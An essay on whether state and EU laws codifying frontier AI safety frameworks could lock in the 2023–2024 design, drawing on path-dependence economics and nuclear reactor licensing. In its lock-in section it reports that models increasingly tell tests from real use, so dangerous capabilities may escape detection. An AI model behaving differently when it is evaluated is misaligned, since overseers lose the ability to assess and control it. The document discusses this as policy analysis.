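# Lock-in and Path Dependence in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

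## What is the 2023–2024 safety framework design, and how did it reach the statute book?

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024, though no law required any of them to do so. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest developers to write one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, contains much the same provision.

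The early frameworks share a design, referred to here as the 2023–2024 design. They cover single models, rely on testing before release, focus on a few capabilities that could contribute to mass death or comparable damage, and leave the developer to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. This design took shape when the science of testing AI models was only a year or two old. Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into a statute, regulation or formal standard, came soon after. This raises the question of whether the law will keep the design in place once better ones appear.

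### One threshold, worked through

The fullest worked example is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. The primer's basic unit is the "if-then commitment." If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even further development, until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

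The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In Karnofsky's example, a model reaches the threshold when it could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. In the primer's notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean better than 10 percent. The reasoning is that few people know how to make such weapons and fewer still would want to, so a model that can act as an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people who could try.

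Ideally, testers would give one group of such novices a basic laboratory and the model, give a second group only search engines and textbooks, and see which group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to learn which steps novices most need help with. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, and most tests in 2024 did this. A model that fails easy questions would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that it would make a good one. Testers also have to work hard to draw out the model's best performance, because a different prompt or an extra tool can reveal an ability that the first attempt missed.

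Under the "then", the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined user from getting weapons advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Both conditions are needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. To check the first condition, a "red team" of specialists tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it fails. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

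Something like this has since happened. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

### How widely companies shared the design

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks that existed before the summer of that year: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The December 2025 edition compared twelve. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.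 Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

These counts call for caution because METR introduced the concept of such policies in 2023 and so is not a detached observer of their spread. The counts also record what firms promised, not whether they carried out tests. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute safety index which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

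The unit of assessment is nearly always the model. Anthropic's version 2.2, for example, calls for a comprehensive new assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. The company defines this as either a fourfold gain in effective computing power on risk-relevant tests or six months of accumulated improvements in getting more out of a model. OpenAI's second version is a partial exception because it also covers "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks on their own, including significant ones that the company deploys only internally.

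"Testing before release" is a slight simplification, because many of the frameworks also provide for tests during training and afterwards. Microsoft's calls for repeating an initial screening at least every six months, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims for quarterly evaluations. But release is the usual checkpoint. Amazon's senior leaders review the safeguards evaluation as part of a go/no-go decision, and Google DeepMind carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model.

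Companies differ most over which dangers to list. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developer's intentions. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs. The threshold for biological risk also varies. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from its model with what the tools available in 2021 offered, while Amazon's threshold is instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Elon Musk's company xAI measures how well its model refuses rather than its underlying capability, and before deployment the model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries.

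The frameworks hardly vary on the last feature. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Executive officers decide at Microsoft, the chief scientist at Cohere and the board at Naver. Outside experts may advise or test, often at the company's discretion, but none of these companies lets them make the final decision.

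### From company policy to law

Anthropic's (2023) policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into "AI safety levels" loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It defined only the current level and the next, because the company thought definitions of all the later ones would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Six weeks later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic's chief executive described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He said he did not want Anthropic's own text "literally written into laws", because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He hoped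 governments would take the best elements of several companies' policies and build testing and auditing regimes from them.

The next step was international but still voluntary. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments together. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each would also set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, assess its models before deploying them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model. Governments could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but the companies would assess whether the remaining risk stayed below them.

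American legislators first tried to pass stricter rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on the operators of computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that the most demanding ones failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

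The first of the modest laws was *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The legislature acknowledged that the idea came from industry. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Because compliance is required, a company that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law and faces civil penalties. Coverage depends partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and partly on the developer's revenue.

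New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that uses "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds a compulsory independent audit. That act also takes effect at the start of 2027, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028.

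Europe adopted a similar design in a different way. The AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four broadly worded duties, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the Code define risk tiers by model capabilities, complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code's list of risks is longer than California's and includes large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

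| Law | Date | Who is covered | Core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in annual revenue | Write, publish and comply with a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | Same compute and revenue lines as California | Write and publish a safety framework |
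| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Closely follows California and New York | Write and publish a safety framework; hire independent auditors to check compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act 2024; Code July 2025 | Models trained with at least 10^25 operations, or that the European AI Office designates; the Code applies to companies that sign it | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity; signatories do this through a framework |

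The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The prototype argument, and the worry about it

Karnofsky had made the fullest case for starting with voluntary promises and moving to law later. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept a conditional promise, since it requires little beyond testing if the capability never appears. Meanwhile, companies can try different tests and safeguards and learn which work in practice. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes this as "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". It also sketches a timetable in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. Once practices had matured, "imaginably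 as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could write regulations based on whatever had proved practical.

In the same primer, Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and that the most important risks might turn out to be ones nobody had yet considered. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He wrote that, in the long run, legal requirements should be stricter than those developers would set for themselves.

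California legislated about a year later, ahead of that timetable, and left out the compulsory audits that were meant to come before regulation. SB 53 did follow Karnofsky's advice that it was too early to prescribe particular commitments. Each developer still sets its own thresholds and may change them, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The details therefore remain easy to revise, but the law has fixed the form. Each developer must write a document about its own models, with thresholds for a short list of catastrophes, and publish a report when it releases a model.

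The worry is that this prototype will become permanent. A company can replace its framework whenever it likes, but a legislature has to pass another bill, and by then developers, auditors and state agencies may have arranged their work around the old form (economists call this lock-in). Testing, which the design relies on most, may already be becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also warn, in general terms, that governments which act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", though they give equal weight to the danger of waiting. If the law does lock in this design, a developer could one day comply fully by running tests that no longer detect dangerous capabilities, while a better method goes unused because no statute requires it.

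## How can an early standard persist after better ones appear?

The theory of lock-in was first developed for technologies that compete for users and was later applied to laws. It starts from path dependence, which means that a present outcome can depend on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and benefits. Hardly anyone disputes this, but some dispute the stronger claim that people can stay stuck with an inferior arrangement even when a better one is available and worth the trouble of adopting.

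### The keyboard story

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spelled QWERTY when nothing in computer engineering required it. He traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters in Sholes's machine tended to jam when the typist struck them in quick succession. The sheet of paper hid the printing point, so the typist might print a string of repeated letters before noticing a jam. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout within months.

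QWERTY's early lead was tiny. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival designs had begun to eliminate the arms that jammed. Some rivals also used a more sensible layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

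David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers got more from a typewriter if trained typists already knew its layout, and typists did better to learn the layout most offices had. Each new QWERTY machine or typist therefore made the layout more useful to everyone else. Typists couldn't easily unlearn the layout, while manufacturers could change a machine's keys at little cost, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Ordinary employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

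David's candidate for a better keyboard that lost is the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. He concludes that the industry had settled "prematurely" on "the wrong system", and that the separate decisions of typists and employers had kept it there.

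### Arthur's model of adoption

W. Brian Arthur, an economist also at Stanford, supplied the mathematics. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out a model that became famous in its 1989 version. The model depends on increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This might happen because users find and fix a technology's faults, or because people gain from using the same thing as their neighbours.

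In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and cannot wait. Each takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, lean towards A, and the other half, the S-types, lean towards B. The order in which they arrive is random. Here is a version with simple numbers:

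| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first, every R-type picks A and every S-type picks B. But an R-type's preference for A is worth only 2 points, and each adopter in B's lead offsets 0.1 of a point. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, R-types choose B as well. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement of the 1989 version, shows that in general the switching point is the initial preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter, which here is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20.

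One technology must eventually win. A's lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type arrives, so at first it moves like a running tally of coin tosses, which eventually passes any fixed limit. Once either technology leads by 21, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. With these numbers, reaching that point takes 441 adoptions on average, assuming that anyone for whom the two payoffs are equal follows their original preference. Even someone who knew every payoff in the table couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on who happens to arrive early.

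The worse technology can also win. Suppose S-types value B at 13 instead of 10. The average adopter now gets 1.5 points more if everyone ends up with B than if everyone ends up with A. S-types will also keep choosing B until A leads by more than 50, so A needs a lead of 51 to win, while B needs a lead of only 21. In a fair coin-toss walk, the chance of reaching one threshold first is the distance to the other threshold divided by the distance between them. A, the worse technology, therefore has a 21 in 72 chance of winning, or about 29 percent, even though every adopter chooses sensibly.

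Escaping lock-in becomes more expensive over time. In the table's example, when B first leads by 21 adoptions, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade the next R-type to choose A. After another hundred adoptions of B, it would take more than 10. Arthur concludes that the economist's usual tools of small taxes and subsidies do nothing once the market has tipped. He suggests that a government might instead pay for the exploration of promising but unpopular options before that happens.

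The result depends on its assumptions. If wider adoption stops bringing further benefits at some point, both technologies can survive. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when a country runs out of good dam sites, the two share the market. The result also assumes that adopters never look ahead and that nobody owns A or B, so no owner can cut prices to win early customers. Critics later emphasized these last two assumptions.

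Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than the model and involved no luck. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. When conditions change, users and the equipment around them have already adapted to the old choice, which keeps better alternatives from being adopted. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) makes a related argument about light-water reactors, which had a head start because the US Navy used them in submarines. The 2023–2024 safety framework design, if it locks in, would probably be another example, because companies chose it as a reasonable response to what they knew about testing at the time, not by chance.

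### When nobody wants to move first

Arthur's adopters act separately and never revisit their decisions, whereas a handful of firms that already share a standard could in principle abandon it together. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a shared standard can still trap such an industry in an obsolete one when the firms have incomplete information, an outcome they called "excess inertia". This doesn't happen in their model if the firms have identical preferences and complete information.

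Firms can stay on an old standard when each is unsure whether the other would follow it to a better one. Suppose two firms each earn 10 on the old standard and would each earn 12 if both moved to the new one. A firm that moves alone earns 6, and the firm it leaves behind earns 8. If each knows the other's figures, either can safely move first, because the other will earn 12 by following and only 8 by staying. But if the first firm isn't sure whether the new standard would suit the second, it gains 2 if the second follows and loses 4 if it doesn't, so it should move only if it thinks the chance of being followed is better than two in three. If both firms put the chance at a half, neither moves, even though each would have followed the other and both would have been better off.

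Changing standards is also harder when it has to happen gradually, because the first to switch bear more than their share of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) point out in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. They also describe the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which an industry can switch too readily because those who leave the old standard need not take into account the losses of those who stay. A slow change of standard therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

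A regulator could overcome excess inertia by requiring everyone to switch on the same day, but only if the rule it enforces can itself be changed. This condition makes the analogy between technologies and laws important. But economists first had to settle whether harmful lock-in happens even in markets.

### The case against

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), the theory's most persistent critics, reviewed records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. If they are right, the theory's most famous case shows that an early standard persisted, but not that it beat a better one. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) still blame David's article for cementing misconceptions about the subject.

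Experimental evidence also counts against the theory. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets to see whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. They concluded, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The experiments did not test whether legislation can keep an inferior standard in place.

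The critics' more lasting contribution is a way of sorting claims. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) observed that the term had spread to almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns. Liebowitz and Margolis had already complained in 1995 that writers would establish a weak version of the claim, which everyone accepts, and then draw conclusions that only a strong version supports. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separated three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats.

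First-degree path dependence does no harm. If VHS and Beta had been equally good, chance might have favoured VHS and people would then have had reason to stay with it, but nobody would have lost anything. In the second degree, a choice turns out badly in ways that nobody could have foreseen, as would have happened if Beta had later unexpectedly proved the better format. People might regret such a choice, but Liebowitz and Margolis refuse to call it inefficient, because nobody knew enough to do better. In the third degree, somebody knew or could have found out that another choice was better, and there was a feasible way to achieve the better outcome, but it didn't happen. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of error "remediable", a term from the economist Oliver Williamson, and count only this kind as a market failure.

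Liebowitz and Margolis think an early standard rarely persists once a better one is known, because a known improvement is also an opportunity for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, all adopters are of the same type. The first gets 10 for choosing A and only 4 for choosing B, but B's payoff grows faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. They all choose A and never discover what they missed. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody who owned B, perhaps through a patent, could subsidise the early users and recover the money from later ones. And if everyone knew the payoffs and expected a large market, they could all choose B from the start. In their view, the error lasts only if those who know B is better can't make money from knowing it, and users consider only their next payoff.

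The history of video recorders fits their account fairly well. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer but Sony had adopted VHS. Betamax had an early lead, and the market had a shared standard and increasing returns, but VHS still won because buyers wanted the longer recording time.

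The critics' position has a difficulty too. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if nobody can arrange a switch because organising it would cost too much, the switch wasn't worth making, since the cost of organising it is a cost like any other. Taken far enough, this argument makes lock-in impossible by definition, because any obstacle to a change can be counted as a cost of the change. Still, it is fair to ask, as they do, for a specific, feasible alternative from anyone who says a law is out of date.

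### Why laws may be harder to leave than technologies

The critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote in a legal encyclopedia that claims of harmful lock-in lacked empirical support in private markets, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the problem should be worse in politics. He started from four conditions that Arthur had identified as sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the eventual winner. The economic historian Douglass North had already found all four in institutions. When a new statute passes, for example, officials and companies pay to set up procedures, get better at running them, fit them to one another's, and plan on the statute's survival.

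Liebowitz and Margolis rely on profit-seekers to move a market off an inferior standard, and politics mostly lacks them. Nobody can patent a better statute, subsidise its first users and collect from the later ones. Customers can leave a company that sells a bad product, but people who dislike a law generally can't opt out of it. Mistakes are also harder to notice in politics, because it has no measure as clear as price and the chain from a policy to its results is long. Rules against rare disasters are presumably an extreme case, because ten years without a disaster would look much the same whether the rule had worked or the danger had never existed.

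Even a legislator who sees the mistake may have little reason to correct it. A switch causes difficulties early and brings benefits late, often when somebody else is in office. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Legislators may also deliberately make a law hard to change because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. When a rule gives one group authority over others, the group can use that authority to rewrite other rules in its own favour, so a small initial advantage can grow.

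As evidence that political arrangements last, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on large American voluntary associations. She found 40 founded before 1900 that at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Ten were still above that threshold a century or more after their founding. But they may have lasted because their members still valued them, and the count does not show that they prevailed over a better alternative. On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, it is evidence only of first-degree path dependence. Pierson supports the stronger kind with persuasive reasoning about incentives, but not with a count of bad laws that outlasted known improvements.

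Pierson also recognises, in a footnote, that governments, unlike markets, can order everybody to change at once, as the British government did with the metric system. The main difficulty there was getting people to switch at the same time, as in Farrell and Saloner's example, and a legal deadline solves that problem. Pierson doubts that governments will often manage this when the switch itself is expensive. Changing a safety rule could be cheap or expensive. Adding a section to a document they already publish would cost developers little, but replacing what the law measures could require new tests, new staff and new powers for the regulator.

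### Change without repeal

Institutions can change a great deal over the years without any dramatic break, but the argument so far has treated a rule as something that either stays or goes. *Beyond Continuity* (2005), edited by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, and *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), edited by James Mahoney and Thelen, collect studies of this gradual change, and the editors named the ways it happens.

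Layering is reform that adds new rules to an old structure without replacing it. For example, a government that can't change a public pension may create tax-favoured private accounts alongside it, and over decades the accounts may come to matter more than the pension. Illinois's AI law looks similar because it adds a compulsory audit to the template from California and New York.

Drift happens when a rule's text stays the same while the world changes. A minimum wage fixed in dollars, for example, buys less each year as prices rise, even though no one has voted to cut it. People can cause drift by blocking updates to the rule, without winning a vote to change it.

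Conversion means using an existing rule for a purpose its makers didn't intend. Thelen's best-known example is an 1897 German law on craft training, which conservatives meant to support independent artisans against the labour movement. German unions later fought to keep the training system that grew out of it.

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where the defenders of a rule can block its repeal and officials have little freedom to reinterpret it. Conversion is more likely where officials have that freedom and the defenders are weaker. Drift requires strong defenders and some leeway in how people apply the rule.

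Lock-in is harder to judge because the wording of a law is a poor guide to whether the law has changed. If the tests that a statute requires stopped working, that would be drift, even though the wording stayed the same. The same wording could also let a regulator demand much better evidence than anyone had in mind in 2025. A legislature could pass an amendment every year and still leave the weakest part of the original design untouched.

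### A test for lock-in

Together, these arguments imply that a design is locked in if a better one is available, people know that it is better, switching would be worth the cost, and the switch still doesn't happen. Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence also includes errors that somebody could have avoided but that can no longer be fixed. This test leaves those errors out because a legislature can act only on the choices it has now.

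| Condition | What would show it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A better design is available | A specific alternative that someone could write into law and enforce | The old design persists, but does no avoidable harm |
| People know that it is better | Evidence that lawmakers or regulators could obtain now | The problem is ignorance, and the remedy is research |
| Switching is worth its cost | Gains larger than the cost of new tests, new staff and the disruption of changing over | Keeping the old design is the right decision |
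| The switch does not happen | The old design still governs what developers do, after a fair chance to change it | The old design was slow to change, but not locked in |

By this standard, QWERTY is at best unproven, because the evidence does not meet the first two conditions. Video recorders do not meet the last condition, because buyers did leave Beta.

The third condition needs a rule about what to count, or the circular argument about costs comes back. Liebowitz and Margolis judge a change by whether its total gains exceed its total losses, even if some people end up worse off. On that basis, the business a testing company would lose under a new law counts as a loss. The company's success in persuading a legislature to keep the old law doesn't count, because that is one way lock-in works. If it did count, no law with determined defenders could ever fail the public.

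The fourth condition depends on how long we are willing to wait. Some delay is sensible while evidence about a new method is still coming in, and a legislature that meets for only part of the year can't respond in a month. For laws as recent as California's, failure to switch so far is weak evidence of lock-in. Stronger evidence would be a proposal that met the first three conditions but failed because people had already arranged their work around the old design.

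## Did rules written for light-water reactors hold back other nuclear designs?

Nuclear power is the closest regulatory precedent for the worry about lock-in in AI safety frameworks. Light-water reactors took an early lead, American regulators wrote detailed safety rules around them, and for half a century anyone who wanted to build another type had to deal with those rules. It is much less clear that the rules explain why so few other types exist.

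Every reactor needs a coolant to carry heat out of its core, and most also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so they split more uranium. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the most common version, the water circulates at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so it stays liquid at roughly 300 degrees Celsius. Canada's heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons and lets the reactor run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors blow carbon dioxide or helium through a core built of graphite. Fast reactors have no moderator and are usually cooled by liquid sodium, while molten-salt reactors use a liquid salt. Sodium and salt boil at such high temperatures that neither has to be under much pressure.

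### How light water got ahead

Cowan's 1990 study treats reactors as a case of Arthur's model, in which the US Navy gave light water its early lead. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose pressurised water because he wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. The cost of electricity on land had little to do with that choice. The *Nautilus* went to sea with a pressurised-water reactor in 1955. But according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the quickest way to get a civilian power station was to have Rickover's team adapt a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after site work began.

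The government paid for much of the early development, and the manufacturers then subsidised the plants. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 complete light-water plants at a fixed price. Both companies lost heavily on these "turnkey" plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), but the low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a nuclear plant would cost and to order more without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the existing plants before reliable figures for construction and operation were available. Like Arthur's adopters, they committed themselves before anyone knew how the options would turn out. Cowan argues that light water was entrenched by the time other types were ready for the market.

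Cowan also starts from the view that light water was technically inferior to its rivals. This part of the argument is weaker, because nobody has built nearly as many gas-cooled or sodium-cooled plants, so nobody knows what the fiftieth would have cost. As with QWERTY, the history is good evidence that a head start matters, but it leaves doubt about whether the wrong design won.

### Rules that came after the choice

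The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, adopted its general design criteria in 1971. The criteria, an appendix to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, set minimum engineering requirements for things like cooling systems, control rods and the containment building. By then, American utilities had been ordering light-water plants in large numbers for several years. The criteria therefore can't explain why light-water reactors got ahead of other designs, though they might help explain why they stayed ahead.

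The criteria are legally binding only for water-cooled plants. They serve as guidance for every other type, as explained in *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the old commission's regulatory work in 1975. The developer of a sodium-cooled reactor, for example, proposes its own criteria and needs no exemption from the official ones, but it must give a safety justification for each one it omits.

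The guidance also indicates how badly the criteria fit. Of the 55 criteria, staff marked 16 as not applicable to a modular helium-cooled reactor, including emergency core cooling and all eight specific to the containment building. Staff also had to write new criteria, eight for sodium-cooled reactors and three for the helium-cooled type, to cover some features that the old ones did not. For example, sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, hazards that people writing rules for water-cooled plants had no reason to consider. Ill-fitting rules can therefore require useless work and also leave real hazards uncovered, and the second fault is worse for safety.

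Exemptions did become necessary elsewhere in the regulations. In a draft white paper, staff at the NRC (2021) listed the provisions that apply to every power reactor but make sense mainly for light-water ones. Three of them give the flavour:

- **Pressurised thermal shock.** Cold water rushing into a hot, pressurised steel vessel can crack it, so applicants must describe their protection against this. Staff knew of no other type of reactor whose operating conditions would allow it to happen.
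- **Leaks from containment.** Applicants must assume that radioactive material escapes from the core into a containment, then calculate how much leaks out. Some gas-cooled designs instead rely on a coating around each fuel particle to hold the material in, and may have no conventional containment building.
- **The coolant pressure boundary.** The regulations define safety equipment partly by its role in keeping intact the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant. In a light-water plant these are a barrier against radioactive release, but in some other designs they have no such function.

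To grant an exemption, the NRC must find that it is lawful, creates no undue risk to the public and is consistent with national defence and security. At least one "special circumstance" from a list in the regulations must also apply. The burden on applicants varied widely. Where a rule merely referred to a light-water requirement, staff were willing to accept a statement that the reactor was not a light-water design. Other exemptions required extensive technical argument, and applicants could not be sure in advance how much would satisfy the reviewers.

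### Decades of repair

The first large reform, Part 52, came in 1989. Under Part 50, a company gets a permit to build and later applies for a separate licence to operate. Part 52 lets it apply for both together, and lets a manufacturer have a standard design approved in advance. Part 52 changed the procedure but kept the old technical assumptions through cross-references. For example, any applicant for a combined licence must describe a programme for measuring containment leaks, and the provision refers to an appendix of Part 50 that covers only light-water reactors.

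The NRC and the Department of Energy began a joint project on the design criteria in July 2013. The department sent its proposals in December 2014, and a first NRC draft in 2016 drew more than 350 comments. Industry commenters complained that parts of the next draft treated the old criteria as binding on advanced reactors (NRC, *Public Comments on Non-LWR Design Criteria*, 2017). The NRC issued the final version in April 2018, almost five years after the project began. It states that the old criteria are not binding on advanced reactors, and following the new guidance is also voluntary.

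The 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" licensing framework by the end of 2027. The agency finished the new rule, Part 53, in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April 2026. In its notice, the NRC acknowledges that the existing requirements were developed primarily for light-water reactors. Broadly, an applicant under Part 53 must show that the plant keeps risks low enough, but has more freedom to choose the equipment that does so.

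Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) points out that Part 53 is optional and leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place. Adding a new framework alongside the old ones is a clear case of layering. In exchange for the freedom Part 53 gives them, applicants have to build robust risk models and prove that their design meets the safety criteria, which Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes as "increased analytical responsibility". A company with a familiar design may well find the older, checklist-style rules easier.

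Political pressure for faster licensing grew over the same period. Congress passed another reform act in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed up its reviews. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as perhaps the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC finalised a narrower change that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still identify any differences from the commercial reactor that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

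### What the recent permits show

The NRC began approving non-light-water designs before Part 53 arrived, which suggests that ill-fitting rules were not the main obstacle.

| Plant | Coolant | Construction permit | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Tennessee (test reactor) | Molten salt | December 2023 | 25 months |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee | Molten salt | November 2024 | 16 months |
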